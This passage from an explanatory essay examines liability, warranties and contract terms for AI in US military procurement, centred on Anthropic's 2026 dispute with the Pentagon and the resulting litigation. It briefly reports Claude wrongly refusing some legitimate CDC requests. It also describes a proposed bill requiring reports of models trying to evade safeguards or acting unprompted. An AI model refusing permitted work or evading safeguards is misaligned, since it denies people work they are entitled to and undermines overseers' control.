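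The case led to the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a company is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers known to the company but not to the government.

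It is unclear how this defence would apply to a trained model. A vendor could argue that the Pentagon approved a 1% failure rate and that the model met it. The family of a person killed in error could reply that the Pentagon specified only a result and left the design to the vendor, and that nobody in government considered what the weights do. The Supreme Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The defence would not apply there, because the officer made no decision about the hatch. A general-purpose language model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf looks a lot like the stock helicopter.

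The duty to warn helps buyers such as the Pentagon because it gives vendors a reason to report failures in detail. A vendor that learns about the concrete pads keeps its protection if it reports them, but may lose it if it stays silent.

Claims against a vendor face a further obstacle when the deaths occur in combat. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people whom the armed forces fired on in combat, even by mistake. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The victims of a faulty weapon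 therefore bear the loss unless a court or government shifts it to the vendor or the taxpayer.

### Advertising and standard terms

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in anything. OpenAI's terms of use at the time told customers not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published that year disclaimed any warranty that the output was accurate or error-free, and generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. But both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, a risk they could estimate and partly control.

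Suppose a headquarters pays $2 million a year for its planning agent under such terms. If a bad plan leads to the loss of $30 million worth of vehicles, the headquarters could recover at most $2 million, and probably nothing, because the vendor never promised that the plan would be good. Military contracts can include different terms, and the companies have not published theirs in full. Still, a buyer can learn more about what a company will guarantee from the warranty clause than from the launch event.

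### Anthropic's refusal

Vendors usually disclaim responsibility in the small print and let the customer decide how to use the product. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to supply its model Claude for two uses.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to include the words "any lawful use" in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label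 it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not have removed that objection.

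The statement includes no failure rate and no threshold for "reliable enough", so outsiders can't tell how far short Claude fell or what result would change Anthropic's mind. This omission is less serious in a refusal than it would be in a promise, because the party that wants to use a system in a weapon needs evidence that it works. Research on language models in wargames and long tasks also supports caution. But the claim covers only general-purpose models like Claude. A narrow system that detects launchers might be reliable enough for some weapons, and its vendor would have to show that with tests.

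The parties could have signed a contract that allowed every lawful use but warranted the model only for listed uses, with a Pentagon official accepting the risk of the others. Anthropic would then not have had to vouch for something it did not believe. This probably would not have ended the dispute, because Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that endangers American soldiers and civilians.

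### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the meeting on 24 February, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He objected to terms that would constrain the department beyond the law, and wrote that Anthropic had wanted an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, he traced this claim to a December meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.

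That is the department's strongest argument, if his account is right. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone, and elected officials are accountable for military decisions in a way that companies are not. A vendor's safeguards can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

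Michael also feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a war. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Media reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

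The technical evidence contradicts the fear about copies already in use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed copy, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. A deployed copy also does not degrade by itself. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions.

The Pentagon also denied wanting the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who decides how the AI is used. But "human involvement" can mean approving each shot or only switching the weapon on, and the second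 can be enough under Directive 3000.09.

### Two courts, two definitions

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the five o'clock deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced soon afterwards that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

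Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit the definition in the first law, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and based its case on a lack of trust. The court also said that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendors.

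On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That designation was made under a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" manipulates a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the two-judge majority's holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The judges answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

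The third judge, Karen Henderson, argued that the law is aimed at deception and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Every developer shapes its next model through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to all of them, which may discourage vendors from telling the Pentagon what their products should not do. The effect might be limited, though, because the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and a vendor does not refuse a term by reporting a high failure rate and leaving the decision to the Pentagon.

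On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by early December, so the second designation still stands.

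### The terms other companies accepted

Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May accepted the words "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI had already announced a deal on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

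The extract OpenAI published from that deal allowed all lawful purposes, but stated that the Pentagon would not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit resembles Anthropic's restriction, but it changes whenever the policy does, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same until Anthropic agreed to change it. The Pentagon is under orders to update the relevant policy, Directive 3000.09.

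OpenAI said that it would also keep its own safeguards around the models. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business Anthropic lost, and outsiders cannot test the safeguards to see who is right. Some OpenAI and Google employees did not share their employers' position and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

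None of the published terms includes a failure rate. A company that accepts "any lawful use" agrees not to object to how the Pentagon uses its model, but makes no promise about how well the model will work. The law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so the Pentagon has to find out whether the model is good enough.

### What contracts now require

Memorandum 11 made the Pentagon's position in the dispute a policy for all national security agencies. The evidence about Claude shows that a vendor can accept the memorandum's ban on disabling or modifying a system without approval if the model runs on the Pentagon's own servers. Accepting the ban is harder for a vendor that runs the model on its own computers, because whoever controls the computers can switch the model off. The ban also creates a safety risk, because a vendor that discovers a dangerous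 fault can't correct it until the government agrees.

The memorandum also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose repeated conduct is inconsistent with the policy, either "for default or for convenience". After a termination for convenience, the government normally pays for the work done so far, whereas a vendor in default may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But reliability is part of the same policy, so the order as worded could also apply to a vendor that keeps delivering unreliable models.

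The department issued more detailed contract language on a different subject, Trump's order against "woke AI". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October with templates for applying the order. One helps a project choose what vendors must disclose, another lists the documents bidders must submit, and a third is wording for the contract itself. The order requires language models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. No model could fully comply with this requirement as written, because all of them make some false statements. A buyer could turn it into a claim that a vendor can sign by setting separate limits on wrong answers and refusals to answer, as with the planning agent's bridges.

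Contractors may also have little to disclose. The memo acknowledges that they generally have less information the further they are from the model's developer. A small firm that builds the planning agent on another company's model may not know what the training data contained. In that case, it cannot honestly warrant the data, and the Pentagon would need a promise from the developer as well.

The GAO's April 2026 report, which examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements, shows what happens when a contract lacks such terms. Project Maven began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries they needed. They have since added model performance measures to the requirements for follow-on contracts, and they now try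 out several vendors with small contracts before committing to a large one.

Civilian agencies had similar trouble. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought one AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Another vendor's model, which assessed storm damage from the air, had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. Officials expected it to be less accurate in regions its training images did not cover, but they did not write this down. FEMA renewed the arrangement for a year before retiring the system.

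In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before they buy it, using data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles what the system will process in use. This is close to what the detector's acceptance test needs. But the guidance exempts national security systems, which include most weapons, so the Pentagon has to write the requirement into its own contracts for those systems.

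Good contract terms cost buyers money, because a vendor that warrants each monthly update has to keep testing. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting software for its new XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and is looking for cheaper licences. Buyers will face the same choice over guarantees, where they can pay the vendor to carry more of the risk or pay less and carry it themselves.

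### Proposals in Congress

One of two proposals to put some of these terms into law is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, so that a later secretary could not waive it as mere policy. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The draft would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

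Vendors could comply with most of this. They can build a stop button and prove that it works. The draft also requires records of the "data and logic" behind the selection of targets, which is harder for a trained model. A vendor can store the image, the score and the version, but nobody can yet extract the full reasoning from the weights. Any competent vendor could certify the "logic" if the term means the threshold and the rules around the model, but none could honestly do so if it means a complete account of why the detector flagged a lorry.

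Vincent describes a separate bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who can access their models' weights, attempts by models to evade safeguards, and actions that models took unprompted. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising how serious they were. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

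A register of failures would be especially useful for setting failure rates, provided it also records how often each system ran without failing. The Banks–Gillibrand reports would help less because they mainly cover security and alarming behaviour. A detector that misses 5% of launchers instead of 1% might never trigger a report. Small firms build many of these detectors and would also fall below the $100 million threshold, so the Pentagon would have to get their figures through its contracts.
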